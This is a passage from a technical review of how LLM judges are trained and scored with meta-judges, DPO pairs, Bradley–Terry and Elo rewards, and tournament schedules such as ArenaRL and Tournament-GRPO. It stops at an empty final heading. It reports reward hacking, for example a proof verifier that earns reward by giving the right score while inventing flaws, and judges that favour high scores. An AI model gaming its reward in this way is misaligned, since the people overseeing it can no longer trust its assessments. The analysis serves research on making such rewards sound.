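The table shows the resulting judges' accuracy on RewardBench and their correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench, which covers 77 kinds of task. Trivedi and colleagues label the two rows for ratings by a model "rationale-judge" and "self-assessment".

| How the pairs were chosen | RewardBench | BiGGen Bench |
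|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Correct scores, at least 2 points apart | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Correct scores, at least 1 point apart | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Majority score, at least 2 points apart | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Rationale-judge | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Self-assessment | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Pairs built from a model's ratings did worse than the best label-based pairs on both benchmarks, and when the model rated its own judgments, training did not improve the judge. Trivedi and colleagues found that their model, like the one in Meta-Rewarding, favored judgments that gave higher scores, even though their prompt told it not to let a high or low score influence its rating. Since this experiment had no battles and no Bradley–Terry fit, the preference for high scores seems to come from how the model rates judgments rather than from how battle results are converted into scores.

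They also tested the written reasoning directly. Three volunteers compared explanations from two judges on items where both judges had given the same score, so that the score could not influence their choice. The volunteers preferred explanations from the judge trained on label-based pairs to those from the judge without DPO in 55% of cases. The gain is modest, but it is evidence about the quality of the reasoning, and the Meta-Rewarding experiment provides no such evidence.

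### Choosing judgments by known verdicts

Several later methods also train on pairs of chosen and rejected judgments but use no meta-judge. *J4R* (2025) trains a baseline judge with DPO. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judges each item 20 times, and the researchers use known verdicts to pair correct judgments with incorrect ones. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) does the same with a judge's own samples, using questions on which GPT-4o had failed to give consistent, correct verdicts. It also adds a small term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the chosen judgment. In *FairJudge* (2026), the chosen judgment comes from a stronger judge and the rejected one from the judge in training.

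When the correct verdict is known, a meta-judge's preference for high scores can't determine which judgment is rewarded. If people had given the seasons answer a 3, the judgment that gave it a 5 would be rejected, however a meta-judge rated that judgment. But labels can only separate judgments with different verdicts. When all 20 judgments of an item were right, or all were wrong, *J4R* had no pair to train on, so it used the item to train the judge to give a verdict without reasoning. A meta-judge could still have compared the reasoning in those judgments.

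Chu and colleagues train a judge without human verdicts or a meta-judge, using pairs of answers labeled by how the system produced them. One kind of pair comes from two models in the same training loop, one that learns to solve tasks and one that learns to make tasks difficult. The judge learns to prefer the first model's answer, although the model that sets the task may sometimes give the better one.

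By 2026, reinforcement learning had become the main way to train judges, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). A GRPO-style algorithm usually rewards a judgment if its final verdict matches a known label, which gives every token in the judgment the same credit. A judgment that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason therefore gets the same reward as one that reaches it for a good reason.

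### Rewarding the verdict and the reasoning

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) brought back the meta-judge to deal with bad reasons. Its judge, called a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. When only the score was rewarded, the verifier could earn the reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented problems.

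To close it, the researchers had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to reproduce those ratings. It reads one analysis at a time and checks whether the problems are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward is then

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score, $s$ is the expert's score and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating from 0 to 1. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

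Under this rubric, an expert would probably give the seasons answer 0.5 because its explanation is sound but contains a minor error. A judgment that misses the error and gives 1 can earn at most 0.5, however highly the meta-verifier rates it. A judgment that gives 0.5 and points out the January error can earn 1, while one that gives 0.5 because of an invented error may earn nothing. The expert's score limits the effect of a biased meta-verifier but doesn't remove it. If the meta-verifier gave the correct judgment only 0.5 and the mistaken one 1, both would earn 0.5.

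With the meta-verifier in the reward, its average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Because the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the rating, part of the increase could reflect analyses that fit its biases. This is less of a concern than in Meta-Rewarding because the meta-verifier was trained on expert ratings, but new expert ratings of the final analyses would be stronger evidence.

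Shao and colleagues later used the meta-verifier to create training labels. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and the meta-verifier checked several times whether the problems in each one were real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed these checks, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real problem, it got 1. Other proofs were dropped or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and they report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks. The procedure relies on the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one, which also applies to the January error once a judgment has mentioned it.

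*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) combines the two parts with a stricter rule. Its meta-judge, a model trained on human critiques, predicts a reward for the critique a judge writes when comparing two answers. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the judge's reward is 0 regardless of the critique. If it picks the right one, the reward is at least 1, with a bonus for a good critique. The meta-judge therefore only affects the ranking among judgments with the right verdict.

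The same approach has spread to image judges and other proof judges. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains an image judge by rewarding explanations that identify real faults. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof verifier with GRPO, using a meta-verifier that rates each analysis by its agreement with an expert's. The complete system reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.1 on held-out proofs and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. However, the system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks, so this result does not show how much the meta-verifier's reward contributed.

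## Training experiments that score answers and agent runs

Few researchers have trained a judge on scored judgments, but several groups have used pairwise scoring to train models on their own answers or agent runs. In an agent run, a model works through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model in training, called the policy, produces a group of outputs for each prompt. A judge compares these outputs in pairs, and the results become rewards.

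The mathematics is the same for answers as for judgments, because a Bradley–Terry fit uses only wins and losses. An unbeaten answer still has an infinite score, and scores from different prompts are still not comparable. The comparisons may not be equally reliable, because a judge that can tell which of two travel plans is better may be unable to tell which of two judgments of a plan is more accurate. Answers also contain no scores, so the preference for judgments that gave high scores, which came to dominate the Meta-Rewarding tournaments, cannot arise here.

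### Why researchers replaced scores with comparisons

The simplest reward for an open-ended answer is a score from a judge that sees only that answer. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fails as training goes on, because the policy's outputs become more alike and the judge gives them all nearly the same score, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the researchers had a judge score one group of runs repeatedly, its scores for a single run varied about as much as its scores across runs. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when scores are this close, so it amplifies the noise into full-sized advantages.

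Image generators have the same problem. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one on scores from a reward model, and the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With a different reward model, the colors became oversaturated. The researchers replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats when a separate model compares them in pairs.

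*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested whether LLM judges compare more accurately than they score. Two judges evaluated descriptions of a simulated lander's flights, and the researchers checked the results against the simulator's true reward. Both judges were more accurate when comparing than when scoring. The stronger judge, Flash, ranked flights 1.4 points more accurately than the weaker Flash-Lite but scored them 1.8 points less accurately. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so its scores left half of the pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% for its rankings.

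Comparisons break ties, but they can also give different rewards to outputs that are equally good. ArenaRL ranks the runs in a group and spaces their rewards evenly from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. With eight runs, GRPO's advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, however similar the runs are.

Random errors in the ranking tend to cancel over many prompts, but consistent ones don't. Wang and colleagues describe win rates as robust to small biases in the reward model, which is true when a bias is too small to change any verdicts. But in a group of nearly identical images, a slight preference for darker ones could decide every comparison. The darkest image would then have a win rate of 1 and the brightest 0, even if their scores differed by only a hundredth.

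### Elo ratings as rewards

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) is an early example of training on ratings from pairwise comparisons of answers. Its judge reasons in writing and then must choose the better of two answers, with no ties allowed. The researchers trained the judge with GRPO on about 420,000 answer pairs, with a reward of +1 for choosing the answer labeled as better and −1 otherwise. They then used the 32-billion-parameter version of the judge to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on questions without reference answers.

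The policy generated eight answers to each question, and each answer was compared with four others drawn at random. Each answer's GRPO reward was an Elo rating computed from the judge's verdicts. Drawing opponents at random saves comparisons in large groups, but with eight answers this schedule takes 32, while comparing every pair once would take 28. If the draws are independent, about five of the 28 pairs are never compared and about nine are compared twice.

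During training, accuracy rose steadily on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers present both results only as curves. The curves suggest that the judge's verdicts were useful, but they do not show what the Elo ratings contributed, because there is no matching run with win rates as rewards.

Another experiment in *Reward Reasoning Model* compares two ways of using the same judge's verdicts. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and the judge had to find the best one. A knockout eliminates the loser of each comparison, so it takes seven comparisons. The Elo method uses a round robin, which compares all 28 pairs. The table shows how often the selected solution was correct.

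| Judge | Knockout | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, one verdict per pair | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| 7B, majority of eight verdicts | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| 32B, one verdict per pair | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 32B, majority of eight verdicts | 90.4% | 90.5% |

Elo ratings did better every time, but by at most 0.3 points, while the larger judge added 1.7 or 1.8 points. Choosing the most common final answer without a judge gave 86.8%, and a perfect selector would have reached 91.7%. Most of the possible gain therefore came from the judge, and the rule for combining its verdicts mattered little. The test also covers only the top solution, whereas GRPO uses the ratings of all eight.

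A judge can also supply a training signal without any ratings. In the same study, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on about 80,000 answer pairs that a judge had labeled directly. The model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 18.3 to 55.4 with labels from the 32B judge and to 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o.

### When opponents differ

A fitted score has its clearest advantage over a win rate when the items face different opponents. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using a Bradley–Terry fit in *OpenDeepThink*. Their system selects and revises programs while solving a problem, without any training. It writes 20 programs and compares each with four others drawn at random. With so few comparisons, a program's win rate depends heavily on which opponents it faces.

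On 192 programming problems, a randomly chosen program from the first batch was correct 61% of the time, and the program with the highest Bradley–Terry score was correct 72% of the time. At least one of the 20 programs was correct for 83% of the problems. These results depend on both the judge and the Bradley–Terry fit. In a separate test on 500 pairs, the judge found the better program 86% of the time by comparing the two and 59% of the time by scoring each one alone, so pairwise comparison probably accounts for much of the gain.

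When items meet the same opponents equally often, their ranking in a single fit follows their number of wins. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) rates translation models against the same 20 opponents, and, as expected, its rankings by score and by win rate differ only slightly. Its explanation of the fit's advantage, that a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, can therefore be misleading.

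### Five schedules in ArenaRL

A round robin of $n$ items takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the work. *IRPM* (2026) avoids this by training a reward model that scores answers one at a time. ArenaRL keeps the comparisons but looks for schedules that need fewer of them, because its agent runs are long and take a lot of compute to read.

Its judge, Qwen3-Max, reads two runs, including their reasoning and tool calls, and gives each a score. It does this in both orders, and the run with the higher total wins. Zhang and colleagues tested five schedules:

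- In a round robin, every run meets every other, and its win rate determines its rank.
- In anchor-based ranking, the policy writes one run with random sampling turned off, and the judge compares each of the other runs only with that one.
- In a Swiss system, runs with the same record meet in each round, and nobody is eliminated.
- In double elimination, a run is out after two losses.
- In seeded single elimination, an anchor-based round ranks the runs, and a knockout then pairs the highest seed with the lowest, so that strong runs do not meet early.

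Anchor-based ranking works only because the judge gives numerical scores. If the judge only recorded whether each run beat the anchor or lost to it, the results would not distinguish between runs within either group.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each schedule on travel-planning tasks, using groups of eight runs. They measured how often the trained model's plan beat a reference plan on 250 test tasks, but not how closely each schedule reproduced the round robin's ranking.

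| Schedule | Battles for eight runs | Wins against reference plans |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

All five schedules clearly improved on the initial model, but the differences between them are less certain. If each task counted as one win or loss, a result near 33% would have a standard error of about 3 points. The gap between seeded elimination and the round robin would be a single task, and even the 5-point gap between the round robin and anchor-based ranking could be due to chance.

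Zhang and colleagues call the round robin their "gold standard", but its rankings are win rates from the same judge. If Qwen3-Max prefers plans that sound confident, the round robin will rank those plans first, and a schedule that matches it with fewer comparisons will repeat the mistake. The experiment tests how few comparisons a schedule needs to recover the judge's preferences, not whether those preferences are right. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges that evaluated the trained models, though the researchers found that the LLM evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time.

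The win rate rose to 41.8% with seeded elimination and groups of 16, compared with 16.4% for ordinary GRPO on scores from the same judge. The judge in the GRPO runs saw only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also saw the reasoning and tool use, so the gap does not measure the effect of ranking alone.

### Repeated knockouts in Tournament-GRPO

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Their baselines include a full round robin with win rates as rewards, run with the same policy, training data and judge as the tournaments.

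For each question, the policy writes eight reports. In the simplest version, the judge picks a winner from each pair, the winners advance, and every win earns a point. The knockout then runs several more times with new random pairings. The reward is a report's total points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, plus an extra point for correct formatting.

The table shows overall scores on Deep Research Bench, graded by the same model that supplied the training rewards. The first row is the average for five methods in which the judge scores each report separately.

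| Reward | Judge calls per question | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 or more | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Round-robin win rate | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Eight knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

After one pass, three knockouts beat the round robin by 6 points with a quarter fewer judge calls, and training took 68 hours instead of 89. But in the second pass, three knockouts lost 4.5 points while four gained 8.7. Repeating the knockout mainly averages out the randomness of the draw, so adding a fourth should not make that much difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best design changes as the policy improves. They trained each version only once, so a simpler explanation is that results vary by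 several points between training runs.

They also tried groups of four reports from which two advance, again with one to eight repeats. The average score across all ten tournament versions is 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two, only about a point above the round robin each time. Comparing the best of the ten versions with a single round-robin run therefore exaggerates the tournaments' advantage. One of the separate-scoring methods reached 50.7 after two passes, level with the round robin.

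Stronger evidence for the knockouts comes from a judge that had no part in training. When Qwen3-30B-A3B graded the models after one pass, those trained with one to four knockouts scored 38.6 to 43.1, and the round-robin model scored 35.5. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the same four models scored 51.1 to 52.5, and the round-robin model scored 51.7.

If the knockouts really are better, part of the reason may be that they reward the same ranking differently. Suppose the judge ranks eight reports without error. Round-robin win rates are evenly spaced, so the best report has an advantage of 1.53 and the second-best 1.09. In a knockout with random pairings, the best report always earns 3 points, while the second-best earns 1.43 on average because it may meet the best one early. If points are averaged over many repeats before advantages are computed, the best report's advantage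 is 2.32, the second-best's is 0.61, and the worst's is −0.96 instead of −1.53. With knockouts, the policy therefore learns mostly from the best report.

### From a fitted score to a bounded reward

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bradley–Terry fit as part of the reward. Its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, trains a model to fix software bugs. Normally, each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If all eight attempts at a task fail, they all get 0, so the model learns nothing from them, even if one attempt found the faulty code and another did not.

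The policy therefore also acts as the judge and compares attempts that got the same test result. In the main experiments, it compares only failed attempts. It sees each attempt's actions and results but not the written reasoning, and picks the attempt that made more useful progress. It also rates its preference as slight, clear or strong, which gives the comparison a weight of 1, 2 or 3. With up to four failed attempts, it compares every pair. Larger groups use a Swiss schedule, which takes 20 comparisons for eight attempts instead of the 28 needed to cover every pair.

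A regularized fit then gives each attempt a score $s_i$. The method divides each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, which gives $z_i$, and suppresses values close to zero:

$$u_i = \text{sign}(z_i)\tanh\left(\frac{\max(|z_i| - 0.5,\ 0)}{0.5}\right).$$

Attempts with $|z_i|$ of at most 0.5 fall in the "deadzone" and get no extra reward. For the rest, the method subtracts their average $u$, divides by the largest absolute value that remains, and multiplies by 0.15. The table shows the calculation for four failed attempts with invented scores.

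| Attempt | Fitted score | Standardized | After deadzone | Centered | Rescaled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.045 |
| D | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.49 | −0.59 | −0.70 | −0.105 |

The limit of 0.15 prevents a failed attempt from earning more than one that passes the tests. It also keeps the judge's influence small, because the training algorithm, LOOP, compares each reward with the average of the others without dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO ignores the overall scale of the rewards, so with GRPO the limit would not reduce the judge's influence when all attempts fail.

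Standardizing the scores discards information about how much the attempts differ. With two failed attempts, the standardized scores are always +0.71 and −0.71, so the rewards are always +0.15 and −0.15, whether the judge reported a slight or a strong preference. In larger groups, the deadzone removes attempts near the average, but it cannot remove a whole group of about equally good attempts, because unless all the scores are identical, at least one standardized score has an absolute value of 0.71 or more.

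The centering step can also remove the reward from an attempt that is clearly the best. Suppose one of eight failed attempts stands out and the other seven have equal scores. The seven have standardized scores of −0.35 and fall in the deadzone, which leaves only the best attempt. Centering subtracts the average of the remaining attempts, which is now the best attempt's own value, so it gets no reward. Centering can also place a better attempt below worse ones. With standardized scores of 2.2, 0.6 and six of −0.47, the top attempt gets +0.15, the second-best gets −0.15 and the six worse ones get 0. Centering over the whole group would avoid both problems.

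### What the coding results show

The table compares training on test results alone with training that also uses the judge's rewards. The figures show the share of real software issues that the model fixed in each benchmark, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live Lite, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Qwen3 model and training steps | Verified, tests only | Verified, with judge | Live Lite, tests only | Live Lite, with judge |
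|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The gains are small but appear in every row. Judging added about 20% to the 14B model's training time, but extra training alone does not explain the gain, since 270 steps with the judge beat 400 steps without it. Training with the judge also produced higher scores in all three comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, though for the 14B model at 270 steps the difference was only two successes in 267 attempts. Wu and colleagues report standard deviations across repeated evaluations of one trained model, which do not include variation between training runs.

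The researchers also trained the 14B model with random rewards of the same size in place of the judge's. It fixed 30.9% of the issues on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as the 31.0% with test results alone. It fixed 42.8% at least once in three tries, compared with 45.0% with test results alone and 46.6% with the judge's rewards. The gain therefore depends on which attempts get which rewards, and varying the rewards of failed attempts isn't enough by itself.

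But during training the judge sees the reference patch, a known correct fix for the bug, and the policy does not. The judge can therefore reward an attempt for opening the right file without having to locate the bug itself. Wu and colleagues include the patch to make the comparisons less ambiguous, and they instruct the judge to ignore superficial similarity to it. The experiment has no run without the patch, so it does not show that a model can improve by judging its own work unaided. As in DeepSeekMath-V2, the judging relies on outside information about what is correct.

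Every ten steps, the researchers compared 200 of the judge's verdicts with those of a stronger model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by F1 averaged over the two possible verdicts, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and declined somewhat late in training. Random guessing would give about 0.5. The rewards were useful even though individual verdicts were fairly noisy.

The study also tested the reward calculation with parts removed. The 14B model reached 32.0% without the deadzone and the tanh curve, 32.6% with the deadzone alone, and 33.2% with the full method. Each increase is three issues out of 500, too few to establish that either part helps. No run replaced the Bradley–Terry score with a count of wins.

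### Win rates or Bradley–Terry scores

None of these training experiments shows that Bradley–Terry scores make better rewards than plain win rates. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares Elo ratings with a knockout tournament only for choosing the best solution. ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO each keep one judge and vary how its verdicts become rewards, but neither includes a Bradley–Terry fit. *Pref-GRPO* replaces scores from models that rate each image alone with win rates from a model that compares images in pairs, so the judge changes along with the reward. Behavioral Self-Rewarding uses a Bradley–Terry fit but compares it only with random rewards and with no extra reward.

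In a full round robin, the two rewards are often nearly the same. Suppose eight answers have Bradley–Terry scores spaced 0.5 apart, so each beats the next one down 62% of the time, and their win rates match the model's probabilities. The table shows the GRPO advantages of the top four answers. The bottom four have the same values with a minus sign.

| Reward | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
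| Bradley–Terry score | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Win rate | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Differences this small would be very hard to detect in a training run.

The choice between win rates and a Bradley–Terry fit matters more when one item wins every battle. In the earlier example, a fourth judgment beat A, B and C in every battle, and a fit with a very weak penalty gave those three almost the same advantage. Advantages computed from win rates are 1.60 for the fourth judgment, 0 for A, −0.53 for B and −1.07 for C, so training still favors A over C. Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, an unbeaten item can't shrink the differences between the others in the same way. Win rates also don't require choosing a penalty.

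Bradley–Terry scores should have the advantage in a Swiss system, where winners play other winners, so strong items face harder opponents. Behavioral Self-Rewarding uses this schedule for groups of five or more, so it suits a comparison of the two rewards. A researcher could compute both from the same battles with almost no extra compute. Training enough models to detect a difference between them would take much more, since each of the 14B runs took six to eight days on 64 GPUs.

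## Tests of the scores against correct answers and human labels

Several groups have tested scores more directly than training experiments do, by comparing them with labels from outside the judging model, such as the known answer to a question, the result of running a program or a person's vote. Only one group scored judgments. The others scored answers, agent runs or whole models, so their results apply only partly to judgments.

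### Selecting judgments on JudgeBench

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* has the closest test. It uses JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with pairs of answers and objective labels showing which answer is better. GPT-4o-mini wrote one judgment for each of 350 pairs, and a judgment counted as correct if it picked the better answer. A meta-judge then scored each judgment from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only those above 4.5.

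They modelled their baseline on Meta-Rewarding. GPT-4o-mini scored its own judgments with a one-sentence rubric from that experiment, but without battles or a Bradley–Terry fit. In the multi-agent versions, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored the judgments on seven criteria, such as accuracy and logical soundness. The researchers combined the two models' scores by averaging, by voting, or after a discussion in which one model saw the other's assessment. The table shows the percentage of the remaining judgments that were correct.

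| Selection | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw judgments) | 62.34 | 52.04 | 78.57 | 59.52 | 61.71 |
| Single meta-judge | 73.68 | 60.87 | 71.43 | 66.67 | 68.89 |
| Averaging | 75.00 | 70.27 | 78.72 | 85.71 | 75.56 |
| Voting | 79.07 | 69.23 | 80.00 | 85.71 | 77.26 |
| Discussion | 71.62 | 68.57 | 80.43 | 75.00 | 72.58 |

Every method improved on the raw judgments overall, so the meta-judges' scores contain information about correctness. The size of the improvement depended on the format of the score. When a single meta-judge only labeled each judgment correct or wrong, the judgments it accepted were right 61.6% to 63.4% of the time, depending on the model, which is hardly better than no selection.

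The study does not report how many judgments each method discarded, but some of its percentages fit only one or two possible counts. Only 51 of the 98 reasoning judgments were correct, so to reach 70.27%, averaging must have kept 37 judgments, 26 of them correct, and discarded the other 61 (62%). In math, it must have kept 47 of 56 judgments and discarded 16%. Discussion discarded 52% of the 154 knowledge judgments, and voting discarded either 44% or 72% of them.

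Averaging favored correct judgments in reasoning but not in math. In reasoning, it kept 26 of the 51 correct judgments (51%) and 11 of the 47 incorrect ones (23%). In math, it kept 37 of the 44 correct judgments (84%) and 10 of the 12 incorrect ones (83%).

Voting's 1.7-point lead over averaging is weak evidence that voting is better, because the overall figure for voting has a standard error of about 3 points or more. Voting is also a stricter filter. With only two models, a majority means both, so a judgment passes the vote only if each model scores it above 4.5. Averaging would accept a judgment that gets 5 from one model and 4.2 from the other.

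A weaker model could not pick out its own correct judgments. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 50.29% of the pairs, which is about chance, and on 51.76% of those it kept after filtering its own judgments. The percentages imply that it kept 151 of its 154 knowledge judgments and 52 of its 56 math judgments, so it gave almost all of them a 5. When GPT-4o scored the same judgments with a more detailed rubric, 67.77% of those it kept were correct. This matters for Meta-Rewarding, which started from a similar model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Battles would have forced the model to choose between judgments, but it might still have chosen badly.

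The test provides limited evidence about training rewards. A reward for judges has to distinguish between good and bad judgments of the same question, but the test included only one judgment of each pair of answers, so the meta-judge never had to do this. It could instead raise its accuracy by keeping judgments of easy questions and discarding judgments of hard ones. The overall figures weight the four categories by their original size, so a method can't gain by keeping mostly math, but it can still gain by favoring easier questions within each category.

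Each judgment was also a choice of the better of two answers rather than a score for one answer, so the preference for judgments that award high scores, which dominated the Meta-Rewarding tournaments, could not appear.

### Is comparing more reliable than scoring?

Using battles assumes that a model compares two items more reliably than it scores them one at a time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* tested this assumption in the lander experiment described earlier, with the analysis fixed in advance. It checked the model's judgments of written descriptions of agent runs against the simulator's reward.

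Two Gemini models judged the same 2,046 descriptions in three ways: they scored each one from 0 to 10, ranked all those in a group, or compared two at a time in both orders. The table shows how often the resulting preference between two flights agreed with the simulator. A tie counts as half right, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Scoring each | Ranking a group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
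| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

On pairs judged both ways, direct comparison beat scoring by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.3 to 11.2) and 9.9 points for Flash (6.2 to 13.6). Ranking a whole group worked nearly as well as comparing two flights at a time, and one ranking gives a result for every pair in the group.

Much of comparison's advantage comes from tied scores. About half of the pairs had equal scores and so counted as half right. Where the scores differed, the better flight had the higher score about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. Those pairs were probably easier than the tied ones, so comparison still seems better, but by less than the overall gap. The table contains only single scores, and averaging several would break many of the ties, as it did for GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2.

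Ranking and comparing were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring on clearly different flights, but all three formats were close to chance when two flights were almost equally good. This is a concern for tournaments of judgments, because judgments sampled from one model with one prompt are often very similar.

A later experiment in the same study shows that a judge can pass a test and still fail in training. The task was to land on the left half of the pad, and the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of test pairs. When its rankings became the training signal, the lander crashed in every episode of all five runs. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, which the test had not covered, and the descriptions left out the speeds that distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. With speeds added, nearly all flights that did not crash ended on the left,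 but only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the true objective was used to rank the flights. The judge was still right on only 53% of pairs of nearly equal crashes.

The simulator's label was also imperfect. When one flight came to rest and the other ran out of time, the judges agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs but received no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't cover engine firing, so some of the judgments counted as errors were reasonable readings of the stated goal.

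### Picking correct programs

Running a program against hidden tests gives a more objective label. Zhou and colleagues used such labels to evaluate OpenDeepThink, which uses a Bradley–Terry fit to score programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also judges the programs and never sees the test results.

Each round of comparisons among the 20 programs takes 40 judge calls. A draw counts as half a win for each side, and a weak L2 penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ keeps the scores finite. The system keeps the top quarter unchanged and discards the bottom quarter. It also has the model rewrite the top three quarters, using the judge's criticisms from the comparisons. After three rounds, each program meets ten opponents, and the one with the highest score becomes the final submission. The whole process takes about 285 model calls per problem.

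The first batch of programs gives the cleanest test of the scores because it comes before any rewriting. The table shows how often a program was correct. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the programs in the first batch succeeded.

| Problems | Random program | Highest score | At least one of 20 correct | Highest score after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (75) | 76% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
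| Hard (64) | 11% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| All (192) | 61% | 72% | 83% | 83% |

On medium problems, a perfect selector would raise the success rate by 24 percentage points over a random pick, and selecting by Bradley–Terry score raised it by 19. On hard problems, the scores gained 12 of a possible 39 points. The scores were therefore much better at picking a correct program when correct programs were common than when they were rare. The rare case matters more for judgments, because if only one of eleven judgments identifies the January error, the tournament is useful only if that judgment wins.

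Three rounds of rewriting raised the success rate on hard problems to 36% for a randomly chosen program and 50% for the highest-scoring one. Most of the improvement came from better programs, which the comparisons helped produce by supplying the criticisms. On the 73 problems from the Codeforces programming contests, the estimated contest rating of the whole system rose from 2851 to 3256. This rating is separate from the scores of individual programs.

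Zhou and colleagues also tested selecting programs without comparing them. They asked the judge 14 times whether each program in the first batch was correct and selected the program with the most yes votes. On hard problems, this method picked a correct program 26% of the time, compared with 23% for Bradley–Terry scores, a difference of about two problems. Comparing programs took 40 judge calls instead of 280 but was not more accurate on this batch.

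Their test on 500 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one incorrect program, shows an advantage for comparison close to that in the lander experiment if ties are counted as half right, as they were there. Comparison was right 86% of the time and separate verdicts 59%, but the 59% includes only pairs where both verdicts were right. The judge approved 96.4% of the correct programs but rejected only 62.2% of the incorrect ones, so in most failures it approved both programs, in effect a tie. Counting ties as half right raises the figure for separate verdicts to about 79%, which reduces the advantage of comparison from 27 points to about 7.

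The approach did less well outside programming. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, the highest-scoring answer was correct 58.5% of the time before rewriting and 54.3% after two rounds. The accuracy of the most common answer rose by 3.1 points over the same rounds. Accuracy rose in mathematics, physics and biology and fell sharply in the humanities and social sciences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that selection amplifies noise where the judge cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. That is plausible, but the humanities and social science group has only eight questions, and the overall drop amounts to three or four questions.

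Zhou and colleagues did not also rank the programs by number of wins in the same comparisons, so these results do not show that the Bradley–Terry fit was necessary.

### Rating models against human votes

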